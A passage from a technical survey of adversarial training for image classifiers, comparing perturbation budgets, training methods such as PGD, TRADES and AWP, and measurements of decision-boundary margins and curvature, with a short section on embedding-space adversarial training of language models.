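|---|---|---|
| None (misclassified) | 18.9% | 35.1% |
| Up to 8/255 | 32.1% | 18.3% |
| Between 8/255 and 16/255 | 33.3% | 19.9% |
| Above 16/255 | 15.8% | 26.7% |

Training at the larger budget leaves fewer images with a narrow margin. More images have a wide margin, but even more have none because the network misclassifies them. Among correctly classified images, 41% withstand a 16/255 attack, compared with 19% after training at 8/255. Part of that rise is a selection effect, because many images that used to have a narrow margin are now misclassified and no longer count. We can't tell from the totals which images moved. GAMA may also have missed some successful attacks, so the true margins are probably somewhat smaller than measured.

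Addepalli, Jain and colleagues, in their *Supplementary Material*, also give results for plain PGD training at 10/255. Raising the training budget from 8/255 to 10/255 lowered clean accuracy by 1.7 points and raised accuracy against 16/255 attacks by 2.4 points. Raising it from 10/255 to 16/255 lowered clean accuracy by about 14 more points and raised accuracy against 16/255 attacks by about 9. The first increase therefore lost much less clean accuracy for each point of robust accuracy gained. Accuracy against standard 8/255 attacks was almost the same after training at 10/255 (49.3%) as after training at 8/255 (49.0%).

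Addepalli and colleagues attribute the loss of clean accuracy to conflicting labels. At 16/255, an attacked image of a frog can look partly like a deer, but it is still labeled a frog in training. The training settings may also have contributed. Addepalli and colleagues tuned them at 8/255 to reach a clean accuracy of about 80%, and the same settings may not suit a budget twice as large.

### Why TRADES and AWP lost robust accuracy

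TRADES did worse on every measure when trained at the larger budget. Its accuracy against 16/255 attacks fell by almost half, to about the level of random guessing. Results under Square Attack were similar, so masked gradients are an unlikely explanation. AWP also got worse on every measure, but it was built on TRADES in these runs, so its decline is not independent evidence.

The three methods that gained robustness at 16/255 were plain PGD, FAT and a third called ATES, which also stops attacks early. All of them train the network to give attacked images the correct label. TRADES instead minimises

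loss on the clean image + β · KL(clean prediction, attacked prediction)

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, and β is a weight that the trainer chooses. At a fixed budget, β trades one kind of accuracy for the other. In *ExGrad* (2026), raising it from 3 to 9 lowered clean accuracy from 84.9% to 82.4% and raised accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack from 50.2% to 53.1%.

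The TRADES penalty can be tiny even when an attack succeeds. Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct one a probability of 0.52 on the clean image and 0.48 on the attacked one. The predicted label has flipped, but the divergence is only 0.003. The loss in plain PGD training would be 0.73 on the same attacked image. A network can therefore keep the TRADES penalty low by giving nearly even probabilities, without moving the boundary away from the image. When the budget is large, giving such probabilities may be easier than building a wide region.

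This can't be the whole explanation. Addepalli and colleagues built their method on the same penalty, but gave special treatment to images that may have changed label. Without that treatment, and with the budget fixed at 16/255, the network had the same clean accuracy as AWP, 71.6%, but 25.9% accuracy against 16/255 attacks instead of 15.9%. One difference is that this version creates its training attacks by raising the ordinary classification loss, whereas TRADES raises the divergence, which Addepalli and colleagues found produces weaker attacks. But using the divergence in their full method lowered accuracy at 16/255 by only 1.6 points, so most of the ten-point gap remains unexplained.

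The starting weights matter too. When Addepalli and colleagues started AWP from a network already trained at a smaller budget, its robust accuracy at 16/255 rose from 15.9% to 22.6%, and its clean accuracy rose from 71.6% to 75.3%. The original run had therefore ended at worse weights than AWP could reach.

### Why training can stall

Shaeiri and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST for 30 passes through the data at a range of budgets. At budgets above about 0.35, the loss on attacked training images barely fell. Changing the architecture, the optimiser, the learning rate, the random initial weights or the settings of the PGD attack made little difference. They cite Sharma and Chen (2018), who reported that adversarial training on MNIST did no better than guessing at budgets of 0.4 and above.

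The failure occurred on the training images, so poor generalisation can't be the cause. The task was also possible, since the same researchers later trained a robust network at 0.4 from different starting weights.

Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, in *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020), studied how such a stall can happen. In the simplest case, a model with one weight w gives each input x the score w·x, and is trained on a positive example at x = 2 with the loss ln(1 + e^(−score)). If w is positive, an attacker with budget ε lowers the score to w(2 − ε). At a budget of 1, the attacked score is w, so a larger weight gives a lower loss. At a budget of 3, the attacked score is −w, and the loss rises from 0.69 at w = 0 to 1.31 at w = 1. A negative weight of the same size gives an even higher loss. The loss is therefore lowest at w = 0, where every input gets the same score.

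Liu and colleagues proved that, for linear classifiers with any number of inputs and several classes, setting all the weights to zero minimises the adversarial loss above a certain budget, which makes the classifier constant. As the budget grows, the set of weights that withstand every permitted attack shrinks. Similarly, the weights of the best max-norm classifier for Gaussian classes with independent features become zero one after another.

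The proof does not apply to deep networks, because their loss surfaces are not convex (bowl-shaped). Training a deep network usually starts with weights near zero, which may be a poor solution that the weights have to move away from. Liu and colleagues tracked the first 2,000 weight updates of ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10, at budgets of 0, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. With a larger budget, the gradients were smaller at first, the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly, and the training error took longer to fall. They saw the same effects on MNIST.

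A network can also get stuck permanently. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero for every training image is called dead, and no gradient passes through it. Adversarial training favours dead units because no perturbation can change their output. If every unit in a layer dies, the layers before it stop learning and the layers after it receive the same input for every image. According to Liu and colleagues, this usually happens when the network is narrow and the budget is large. That fits the finding of Mądry and colleagues that adversarial training needs more capacity.

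Larger budgets also make it harder for the weights to settle at the end of training. The gradients of the CIFAR-10 networks had almost vanished by the last 2,000 updates of ordinary training, but in adversarial training they remained, and were larger at larger budgets, so the weights kept moving. Liu and colleagues trace this to sudden changes in the worst perturbation. A small change in the weights can make a quite different perturbation the most damaging one, which makes the gradient jump. A larger budget leaves more room for such jumps.

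### Starting from a smaller budget

Shaeiri and colleagues avoided the stall with a warm start. They trained a network at a standard budget, then continued for only five passes over the data at a larger one. On MNIST, a network trained at 0.3 had 15% accuracy under PGD attacks of size 0.4. After the further training, it had 90%, with clean accuracy unchanged at 98%. Accuracy under attacks of size 0.3 also rose, from 91% to 94%. Starting from ordinarily trained weights did not work, so the initial network had to be robust already.

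To see why the warm start helped, the adversarial loss was computed along a straight line from the starting weights to the final ones. From random weights, the curve was bowl-shaped at small budgets but not at large ones. From the warm start, it was close to bowl-shaped even at the large budget, and the loss at the original budget stayed low along the whole line. This suggests the optimiser had an easier path among weights that were already robust to small attacks. However, a single line is weak evidence about the rest of such a high-dimensional space.

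Raising the budget gradually worked about as well on MNIST. Shaeiri and colleagues started at zero and added 0.01 after each pass, and their network reached 91% accuracy under PGD attacks at 0.4. Liu and colleagues also raised the budget gradually to 0.4, but used a different network and stronger tests. Under Square Attack, accuracy was 80.4% with a constant budget and 83.2% with a rising one. Their constant-budget run did not stall, so 0.35 is not a general limit for training from random weights. The rising budget worked over a wider range of learning rates than the constant one.

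Square Attack also reduced accuracy much more than PGD in those tests. With the constant budget, accuracy was 91.4% under the PGD attack used in training, 11 points higher than under Square Attack. The 90% that Shaeiri and colleagues measured with PGD may therefore also be too high, although they tried several other attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients, and found no serious weakness in that network.

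The CIFAR-10 results are less impressive. Shaeiri and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, a larger relative of ResNet-18, at 8/255 and continued at 16/255 or 32/255. They tested it with 200 steps of PGD:

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 16/255 | PGD at 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained at 8/255 | 87% | 53% | 18% | 1% |
| Continued at 16/255 | 75% | 56% | 32% | 10% |
| Continued at 32/255 | 33% | 28% | 24% | 16% |

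The last network mislabels two thirds of unattacked images, but about half of the images it classifies correctly keep their correct label even under a 32/255 attack. Its 16% robust accuracy is only six points above random guessing. The pattern is the same as in the ResNet-18 runs but much more pronounced, with very wide regions around a few images and most images mislabeled even without an attack.

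Addepalli and colleagues repeated the warm start at 16/255 on ResNet-18 and tested it with the GAMA attack. They also compared a fixed budget with a rising one, using the version of their method that does not treat label changes specially.

| ResNet-18 trained up to 16/255 | Clean accuracy | GAMA at 8/255 | GAMA at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PGD, fixed budget | 64.9% | 46.7% | 26.7% |
| Plain PGD, warm start | 72.0% | 49.2% | 23.0% |
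| AWP, warm start | 75.3% | 47.6% | 22.6% |
| Modified AWP, fixed budget | 71.6% | 47.6% | 25.9% |
| Modified AWP, rising budget | 77.2% | 50.5% | 24.9% |

Under the stronger attack, the warm-start network has 23% accuracy at 16/255, while Shaeiri and colleagues reported 32%. The two networks differ, so the attack doesn't account for the whole gap. But PGD can overestimate a single network's robust accuracy by several points. A network trained with the full version of Addepalli and colleagues' method had 55.4% accuracy at 8/255 under 50-step PGD with 1,000 random restarts, and 50.9% under AutoAttack. For eleven ImageNet classifiers tested in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), accuracy at 4/255 was 2 to 6 points higher under 100-step PGD than under AutoAttack. If the 16% at 32/255 is too high by a similar amount, that network does no better than chance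 at the budget it was trained with.

On ResNet-18, plain PGD training with a fixed budget of 16/255 did not stall, and it produced the most robust network in the table at that perturbation size. The warm start mainly recovered clean accuracy, adding 7 points but lowering robust accuracy at 16/255 by almost 4 points. That tradeoff is useful, but it differs from the result on MNIST, where the network learned nothing without the warm start.

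Raising the budget during training gave a better trade-off, adding 5.5 points of clean accuracy while lowering accuracy at 16/255 by only one point. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, it improved all three measures. Clean accuracy rose from 51.0% to 57.8%, and accuracy at 16/255 rose from 10.0% to 11.3%. Shaeiri and colleagues had tried several rising schedules on CIFAR-10 without success, so the details of the schedule and the training method evidently matter.

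The schedule of Addepalli and colleagues holds the budget at 4/255 for the first quarter of training, then raises it steadily to 16/255 by the end. The average budget is 8.5/255, only slightly above the standard one. Some of the clean accuracy may therefore come from spending less time at large budgets rather than from easier optimisation. Either way, the network needed few passes at 16/255 to become nearly as robust at that budget as one trained with it throughout.

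Gradually increasing the budget helps less at the standard 8/255, where training does not usually stall. Liu and colleagues found that a linear increase raised the clean accuracy of VGG, an older type of network, from 71.8% to 76.4%, with little change in robustness. For ResNet-18, clean accuracy stayed the same and accuracy under their strongest attack rose from 42.7% to 44.3%.

### Robust accuracy in 2025 and 2026

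Robust accuracy at the standard budgets has risen a great deal since the experiments of Shaeiri, Liu, Addepalli and their colleagues, which date from 2020 to 2022. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, reviewed all 186 adversarially trained networks on RobustBench. The best CIFAR-10 network in the max norm has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255. The best ImageNet network has 78.80% clean accuracy and 62.12% robust accuracy at 4/255. Both use MeanSparse, a method by Amini and colleagues that modifies a network after training. The newest entry on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the leaderboard may not include the latest work. A 2025 CIFAR-10 network by Wu and colleagues comes within about 0.3 points of the leader's robust accuracy and has higher clean accuracy.

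Much of the progress came from more data. Wu and colleagues trained a vision transformer, a type of network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, on different mixtures of real CIFAR-10 images and synthetic ones from a generative model. Trained only on real images, it reached 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When 90% of the training images were synthetic, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. In separate runs tested with AutoAttack, training a larger network for five times as long raised robust accuracy from 71.3% to 75.0%.

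Those synthetic images improved clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points each at the same budget. So a large part of the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training at 8/255 is due to having too little data. The same could be true at 16/255, where the controlled comparisons used a small network and only the original training images. Comparing training budgets at the scale of the current record networks would test this, but RobustBench gives researchers no incentive to do so, because each of its four rankings fixes a single budget and none uses 16/255.

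Even at the standard perturbation budget, more scale will not close the gap soon. The survey *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes a CIFAR-10 network that reached 74% robust accuracy after training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ operations. The trend fitted by Bartoldson and colleagues levels off at about 90%, and reaching that level would take on the order of 10³⁰ operations, about a billion times as many.

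Robust networks are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. Bunzel compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a similar architecture. On CIFAR-10, the robust networks' clean accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower at a max-norm budget of 8/255 and 3.5 points lower at a Euclidean budget of 0.5, which Bunzel considers the weaker threat. On CIFAR-100, the average difference was 17.5 points, although many of the ordinary networks in these comparisons were only approximate matches.

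### Recent runs that vary the training budget

Few published experiments from 2025 and 2026 train the same method at several budgets, and most of those that do are about reducing the compute needed for training. *Failure Cases Are Better Learned But Boundary Says Sorry* (2025) is one exception. It reports CIFAR-10 results for a method called ReBAT with and without an increase in the budget to 10/255 late in training. At each run's best checkpoint, the increase lowered clean accuracy from 82.1% to 77.6% and raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 50.7% to 50.9%. For standard attacks, the gain is too small to justify the loss in clean accuracy, which is consistent with the earlier result that training at 10/255 barely changes accuracy at 8/255.

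*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) compares training at 4/255 and 8/255 on medical and biological images. Robust networks trained at 8/255 consistently had slightly lower accuracy on unattacked test images than those trained at 4/255.

Some training methods save computation by replacing the many steps of PGD with a single gradient step. Their main weakness, which appears at large budgets, is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network can learn to resist that one step but remain vulnerable to attacks with more steps. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports results for the simplest single-step method on a large CIFAR-10 network. At 2/255, clean accuracy was 90.8% and accuracy under AutoAttack was 74.7%. At 12/255, clean accuracy was still 80.2%, but accuracy under AutoAttack was zero. A modified single-step method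 had 71.1% clean accuracy and 32.1% under AutoAttack at the same budget.

*SORA* (2026) has a similar comparison at four budgets from 4/255 to 16/255. From the smallest budget to the largest, clean accuracy fell from 87.4% to 61.2% for N-FGSM, which adds random noise before its single step, and from 87.9% to 67.7% for the paper's own method, which adapts its step size. Another method, MultiGrad, kept 74.9% clean accuracy at 16/255 but had 0% accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack. High clean accuracy after training at a large budget can therefore mean that the training attack was too weak to widen the regions around the images.

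*Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trains on a mixture of clean images and attacks of several sizes instead of using a single budget. In one run, a ResNet-18 had 92.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images, 66.7% at 4/255 and 43.5% at 8/255. Addepalli and colleagues trained a plain PGD network at 8/255; its accuracy was 11 points lower on clean images and about 5 points higher at 8/255, although the two papers' training and test procedures differ. Giving clean images more weight in the mixture generally raised clean accuracy but had no consistent effect on robustness to larger attacks.

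### Language models and perturbed embeddings

The question of how large a budget to use also arises in adversarial training of language models. Text consists of separate tokens (words or pieces of words), so an attacker can't change it by a small continuous amount. Searching for harmful changes to the tokens during training takes a lot of computation. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) made training require much less computation by perturbing the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. In their method, called continuous adversarial training (CAT), the budget is the radius of the permitted change to an embedding.

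*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) trains two language models with about 7 billion weights each, Vicuna and Qwen2.5, at seven values of this radius from 0 to 0.1. It measures usefulness, estimated by how often a judge prefers the model's answers, and the success rate of automated jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model comply with harmful requests.

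On Vicuna, the usefulness of models trained with CAT fell rapidly as the radius grew. A variant called ER-CAT, which also controls the singular values of the embedding matrix (a measure of how strongly it stretches different directions), was about as robust to jailbreaks and lost less usefulness. The loss of usefulness at larger budgets therefore depends on the training method, as the loss of accuracy did for image networks. However, the jailbreak tests do not measure robust accuracy at a given radius. Training perturbs the embeddings continuously, while jailbreaks change the text, so we cannot infer from a lower jailbreak success rate how wide the safe region around each embedding has become.

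## Measured distances from data points to the decision boundary

Researchers can estimate each image's margin by searching for the nearest input that the network labels differently. This gives finer detail than robust accuracy at two attack sizes, which only sorts test images into broad ranges of margin. The same kind of search can show whether the boundary is close in one direction or in many, and how much it curves.

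### How to estimate a margin

In *MMA Training*, Ding, Sharma and colleagues (2018) estimate an image's margin by first using a PGD attack to find a direction. They then search along that direction by bisection, repeatedly halving the interval to find where the label changes. If the network is right at the image and wrong at a distance of 1, ten halvings locate the change to within 0.001.

Many studies use DeepFool instead, an attack that approximates each class score by a linear function near the image. For each wrong class, the estimated Euclidean distance to the boundary is then

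lead of the predicted class over the wrong class / length of the slope of that lead

DeepFool estimates a data point's distance to the boundary with each other class by dividing the predicted class's lead in score over that class by the rate at which the lead falls with distance. If the lead is 2 and falls by 4 per unit of distance, the boundary should be 0.5 away. DeepFool moves the point to the nearest estimated boundary, recomputes the gradients there, and repeats until the label changes. The length of the total change is the margin estimate. For the max norm, the divisor is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components.

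Both methods give only an upper bound on the true margin. This bound may be looser for some networks than others, for example when gradient masking hampers the search.

*Not So Robust After All* (Garaev, Rasheed and Khan, 2023) reports CIFAR-10 measurements that show how wrong such estimates can be. With DeepFool, the mean Euclidean distance for a ResNet-50 was 0.17 after ordinary training and 1.37 after adversarial training with Euclidean attacks, a plausible increase. But a ResNet-18 trained against max-norm attacks had a mean distance of only 0.10, less than the 0.18 of an ordinary ResNet-18, even though it kept 57% accuracy under a max-norm PGD attack and the ordinary network kept 7%. Garaev and colleagues therefore question DeepFool's reliability.

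Another of their figures, a mean max-norm distance of 0.303 for a robust ResNet-50, is inconsistent with the network's 5.2% accuracy under PGD at a budget of 0.25. If about 95% of the images have margins below 0.25 and no margin can exceed 1, the mean cannot be above 0.29. This may be because they took both the max-norm and Euclidean distances from a single DeepFool run, so that the max-norm figure describes a perturbation chosen to be short in the Euclidean norm.

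Averages also hide how margins vary between images. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) recommends the robustness–perturbation curve, which plots the share of inputs that a network still classifies correctly as the permitted perturbation grows. This shows the whole distribution of margins. *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* gives an example of how testing at a single budget can mislead. One classifier has a robust error of zero at some budget and 100% at twice that budget, while another has an error of 50% at both. The first therefore looks much better at the smaller budget and much worse at the larger one.

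### How margins change during training

Mickisch, Assion and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Decision Boundary of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepFool to track the average margin of 1,000 randomly chosen images during training. Their main example is a convolutional network trained on Fashion-MNIST for 40 epochs. Under ordinary training, the average margin jumped after the first epoch and then shrank, quickly at first and more slowly later. Training and test images had similar margins. The margins shrank even while the test error was still falling, so overfitting is an unlikely cause.

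Adversarial training replaced half of the images in each batch with PGD-attacked ones. The average margin again jumped after the first pass, but then declined only slightly and stayed much higher than under ordinary training. On MNIST, with a fully connected network, the average max-norm margin rose steadily during adversarial training, and the average Euclidean margin was nearly twice as large as under ordinary training. Since the same architecture could keep wide margins, a lack of capacity doesn't explain why they shrink in ordinary training.

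The PGD attack in these runs used the max norm, but the Euclidean margins widened too. A max-norm margin of 0.1 by itself guarantees a Euclidean margin of only 0.1, even though shifting all 784 pixels of an image by 0.1 moves it a Euclidean distance of 2.8.

Mickisch and colleagues also measured the distance from misclassified images to the point where the wrong label changes. (Under the definition of margin used so far, these images have a margin of zero.) Misclassified images were much closer to the boundary than correctly classified ones, and their distance shrank further during both kinds of training. The suggested reason is that the cross-entropy loss penalises mistakes, so training moves the boundary towards the misclassified images. When the boundary passes one of them, that image becomes correctly classified, but with a tiny margin. Adversarial training has to balance this effect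 against keeping the boundary away from images that are already correctly classified.

These adversarial runs cover only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and the paper doesn't state the perturbation budget ε used in training. They are good evidence that adversarial training widens margins on simple images, but they can't show how the width depends on ε.

### The boundary in many directions

The margin describes the region around an image only in its narrowest direction. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) maps the boundary in many directions around 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class. It compares two ResNet-50 networks, one with ordinary training and one with adversarial training at the standard Euclidean budget of 0.5. Both classified all 100 images correctly.

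For each image, an optimiser looked for the shortest perturbation that changed the label while keeping every pixel in the valid range. It then repeatedly looked for the shortest such perturbation at right angles to all the previous ones, up to 50 directions. Several earlier studies had clipped the pixel values after choosing their directions, which changes the angles. Paiton and colleagues checked two such methods on 100 MNIST images and found that no pair of directions was still exactly at right angles.

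The paper reports the results as accuracies at different perturbation lengths. Dividing these by each network's clean accuracy gives the share of the 100 images for which the boundary is further away than a given distance:

| Euclidean distance | Ordinary network, closest direction | Robust network, closest direction | Ordinary network, tenth direction | Robust network, tenth direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
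| 0.1 | 54% | 95% | 88% | 100% |
| 0.25 | 2% | 88% | 11% | 100% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 72% | 0% | 96% |
| 1 | 0% | 40% | 0% | 81% |
| 2 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 19% |

In the closest direction, the median margin is a little over 0.1 for the ordinary network and between 0.5 and 1 for the robust one. The robust network's margins vary widely, with 28% of the images below the training budget of 0.5, including 5% below 0.1, and 40% above twice the budget. These figures exclude the test images that the robust network misclassifies, about 9% of the total.

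The boundary is also close in many directions. For the ordinary network, it lies within 0.25 of 89% of the images along even the tenth direction. To test between the chosen directions, Paiton and colleagues drew 100 random directions from the space that the chosen ones span and located the boundary along each by bisection. The distance grew smoothly as they added dimensions, mostly over the first few. In a minority of cases, the boundary was much further away between the chosen directions than along them, and this was less pronounced for the robust network.

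For the ordinary network, small adversarial perturbations therefore exist across a broad range of directions, not only at isolated spikes in the boundary, and adversarial training widens the region across that whole range. However, these are only 50 of the 3,072 available directions, and the optimiser selected them because the boundary is close there. The random sampling also counted only directions in which the boundary lay within the valid pixel range, which were at least 40% of directions for the ordinary network and at least 60% for the robust one. In the other directions, the region extends beyond the valid range.

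Results were similar for two much larger networks, both WideResNet-70-16. The larger robust network had wider margins than the robust ResNet-50, which fits its higher robust accuracy, but margins differed much more between ordinary and adversarial training than between architectures. On MNIST, about 70% of the images that the robust network classified correctly had a Euclidean margin above 2, compared with about 2% for the ordinary network.

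#### Curvature

A boundary that bends sharply can be close to an image in one direction and far away in a neighbouring one. To measure this bending, Paiton and colleagues computed the boundary's principal curvatures, which describe how fast it bends in each direction along its surface. A curvature of zero means the surface is flat in that direction, and a sphere of radius r has curvature 1/r in every direction. The calculation requires second derivatives, so they used networks with a smooth activation function. In a test on spheres, their formula was almost exact, while two formulas from earlier papers had large errors.

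For 50 images and ten directions per image, the boundary of the robust network was flatter than that of the ordinary one. This held both near adversarial examples and at points on the boundary between two test images, but the flattening was stronger close to the images. In randomly chosen subspaces the two networks differed less. (The curvature of the loss is a separate quantity, since the loss can bend inside a region whose boundary is flat.)

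Geometry partly links width and flatness. At its closest point to an image, the boundary cannot curve around the image more tightly than a sphere centred on the image with the margin as its radius, or it would come closer somewhere else. Its curvature around the image there is therefore at most 1 divided by the margin, which is 10 for a margin of 0.1 and 1 for a margin of 1. The flattening also agrees with the theory of the best robust classifier, in which the budget penalises having the boundary near the data and so favours shorter, smoother boundaries.

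#### Neighbouring classes

For each image, Paiton and colleagues also recorded which wrong class the network predicted just across the boundary in each of the 50 directions. The robust ResNet-50 usually had a greater variety of classes near an image. They measured this variety by its entropy, which is higher when the neighbouring classes are more numerous and more evenly represented. Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes, for example from 1.41 to 1.98 for deer and from 1.56 to 1.97 for cats, but lowered it for birds and ships. For the WideResNet, the entropy rose for only six classes.

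A boundary made of several nearly flat pieces, each leading to a different class, would explain both the flatness and the wider mix. A step at right angles to the closest direction would never reach a single flat boundary, yet the robust network's tenth direction reaches a boundary within a distance of 2 for 81% of the images.

In line with this, *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) reports that adversarial training increased both the distance d from images to the decision boundary and the standard deviation σ of the Gaussian noise that produced 1% errors. With a single flat boundary, noise causes an error with probability Φ(−d/σ), so an error rate of 1% corresponds to d = 2.33σ. Adversarial training produced the largest departure from this relation among the networks tested, with distances larger than the noise level would imply. A boundary made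 of several flat pieces at similar distances could explain this, because noise can cross any of them. Training on noisy images also increased both quantities, but it raised the noise level more and the distance less. The attack could not move an image further than 1, so the study recorded any larger distance as 1.

### How much boundary lies near the data

Two networks can have the same margins but very different amounts of boundary nearby, for instance if one boundary is flat and the other has many folds. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) proposes a way to measure this amount. For CIFAR-10, the boundary is a 3,071-dimensional surface, and its volume is analogous to the length of a curve on a page.

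Measuring such a surface directly is impractical, so they measure a thin layer around it. If the layer extends a small distance t on each side, then

volume of the layer ≈ 2t × volume of the boundary

just as a thin strip along a curve has an area close to its width times its length. Burfitt and colleagues draw 100,000 random points in a chosen region and attack each with a single gradient step of size t. The share of points whose label changes estimates how much of the region the layer fills. The accuracy of this sampling depends on the number of points and not on the number of dimensions, which makes it practical for images. A single-step attack can miss a nearby boundary, however, so the estimate tends to be too low.

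They apply the method to three regions: the space of all possible images, small cubes around the training images, and small cubes around points where the label changes on a straight line between two training images of different classes. The results for the space of all possible images were noisy. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, the cubes around training images extended 0.05 in each direction, or about 13 colour levels, and t was 0.0025, less than one level.

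The experiments varied the rate of dropout, which switches off random units during training. For convolutional networks, the boundary volume around the training images tended to be smallest at or slightly below the dropout rate that gave the best test accuracy. For fully connected networks, the pattern depended on the dataset and optimiser.

This measure is closely related to the nonlocal perimeter of Bungert and colleagues. Minimising robust error penalises that perimeter, so a larger training budget should leave less boundary around the training images. But a robust network that has more classes close to each image might have more boundary between them. Burfitt and colleagues did not measure any adversarially trained networks, so their experiments do not settle this.

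They also proved that, in high dimensions, the Euclidean and max-norm distances from a point to a randomly oriented flat surface are nearly proportional. If the boundary near most images is almost flat, as earlier measurements suggest, increasing its distance from them in one norm should usually increase it in the other. This may be why max-norm training also widened the Euclidean margins on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

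### Whether margins keep pace with the budget

Most of these studies compare an ordinary network with a single robust one, usually trained at the standard budget. This comparison can't show whether margins keep growing at larger budgets. A margin could double between ε = 0 and the standard budget and then stop growing. Testing this requires a series of networks that differ only in their training budget.

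*Towards the Desirable Decision Boundary by Moderate-Margin Adversarial Training* (Liang, Qian and colleagues, 2022) is the study closest to this topic. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at several budgets and, for the networks trained at 4/255 and 8/255, plotted margins (distances to the decision boundary) estimated with DeepFool. As the budget grew, robust accuracy rose by less and less while clean accuracy kept falling. They attribute this partly to margins larger than robustness requires.

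For the network trained at 8/255, Liang and colleagues found that the correctly classified training images between the 40th and 70th percentiles of margin had an average margin only slightly above 8/255. At least 40% of the correctly classified training images therefore had margins no larger than that average, even though the network had trained on them. In the runs of Addepalli and colleagues at the same budget, about 40% of the correctly classified test images had margins below 8/255. Among the training methods that Liang and colleagues compared, TRADES left the fewest images with small margins.

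Tables of robust accuracy at several attack sizes provide further evidence. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports PGD results for two Fashion-MNIST networks, trained at max-norm budgets of 0.1 and 0.2. The network trained at 0.1 had 86.0% clean accuracy, 73.0% accuracy under attacks of size 0.1 and 8.4% under attacks of size 0.2. The network trained at 0.2 had 84.4%, 75.3% and 68.2%. The table below compares the quartiles of the margin for these networks with those for the plain PGD runs of Addepalli and colleagues on CIFAR-10, counting the margin of misclassified images as zero.

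| Training budget | Lower quartile of margin | Median margin | Upper quartile of margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.1 | just under 0.1 | between 0.1 and 0.2 | between 0.1 and 0.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | just over 0.1 | above 0.2 | above 0.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | between 0 and 8/255 | just under 8/255 | between 8/255 and 16/255 |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 0 | just under 8/255 | just over 16/255 |

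On Fashion-MNIST, the typical margin grows roughly in proportion to the training budget. Among correctly classified images, 85% have a margin above 0.1 when the network is trained with a budget of 0.1, and 81% have a margin above 0.2 when the budget is 0.2. Clean accuracy hardly changes. The narrowest margins grow much less. The share of all images that the network misclassifies, or that an attack of size 0.1 can flip, falls only from 27% to 25% when the budget doubles.

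On CIFAR-10, doubling the perturbation budget does not increase the median margin. The widest quarter of margins grow, while the narrowest quarter fall to zero because the network misclassifies those images. A warm start or a gradually rising budget gives nearly the same median. For the ResNet-50 that Shaeiri and colleagues continued training at 32/255, the median margin was zero.

These quartiles do not show how the distance changes for individual images, but the nearly constant median on CIFAR-10 is hard to reconcile with the idea that ε sets the width of the region around every point.

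Margins can also widen without a larger budget. The larger network that Wu and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255, mostly on synthetic images, has a lower-quartile margin of about 8/255.

Ding and colleagues give a theoretical reason why the narrowest margins may not widen with a larger budget. They show that adversarial training raises a lower bound on an image's margin when ε is smaller than that margin, but only an upper bound when ε is larger. An upper bound can rise without the margin growing.

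Suppose the boundary is 3 levels from an image and the budget is 16. The attack may end 16 levels away, far past the boundary, and training then lowers the loss at that distant point. This may leave the loss 3 levels away unchanged, in which case the boundary does not move. If the attack stopped at the boundary, lowering the loss there would push the boundary outwards. Ding and colleagues base their max-margin training on this idea. A large fixed budget therefore suits images that already have wide margins better than those close to the boundary.

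## The shape of the loss around each input

An image's margin is its distance to the nearest decision boundary. Between the image and that boundary, the loss may climb steadily or stay close to zero until just before the label changes. PGD follows the slope of the loss, so this shape affects whether an attack finds the boundary, and therefore which examples adversarial training learns from.

### How to draw a loss surface over inputs

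To draw the surface, keep the weights fixed, take an image x and two directions a and b, and compute

height at (i, j) = L(θ, x + i·a + j·b, y)

on a grid of values of i and j. Yu and colleagues usually choose a random direction for a and the direction of a single attack step for b. If each unit along b shifts every colour value by one level, the point (0, 8) is the image after a one-step attack at 8/255.

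A slice of the loss along two random directions would make almost any network look robust, because random perturbations usually do much less damage than adversarial ones of the same size. Suppose the loss is linear and all 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image influence it equally. Moving every value by one level in the harmful direction raises the loss 3,072 times as much as moving a single value. If each value moves in a random direction instead, most of the effects cancel, and the typical change in the loss is only √3,072, or about 55, times as much as from moving a single value. A random perturbation would therefore have to be about 55 times larger to do the same damage. In the plots of an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the boundary was far away in a random direction but less than one level away in the attack direction.

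Even a slice that includes the attack direction leaves out the other 3,070 dimensions. The attack direction comes from the gradient at the image, and a different direction may raise the loss more further out. A coarse grid can miss a narrow spike in the loss, and each plot covers only one image.

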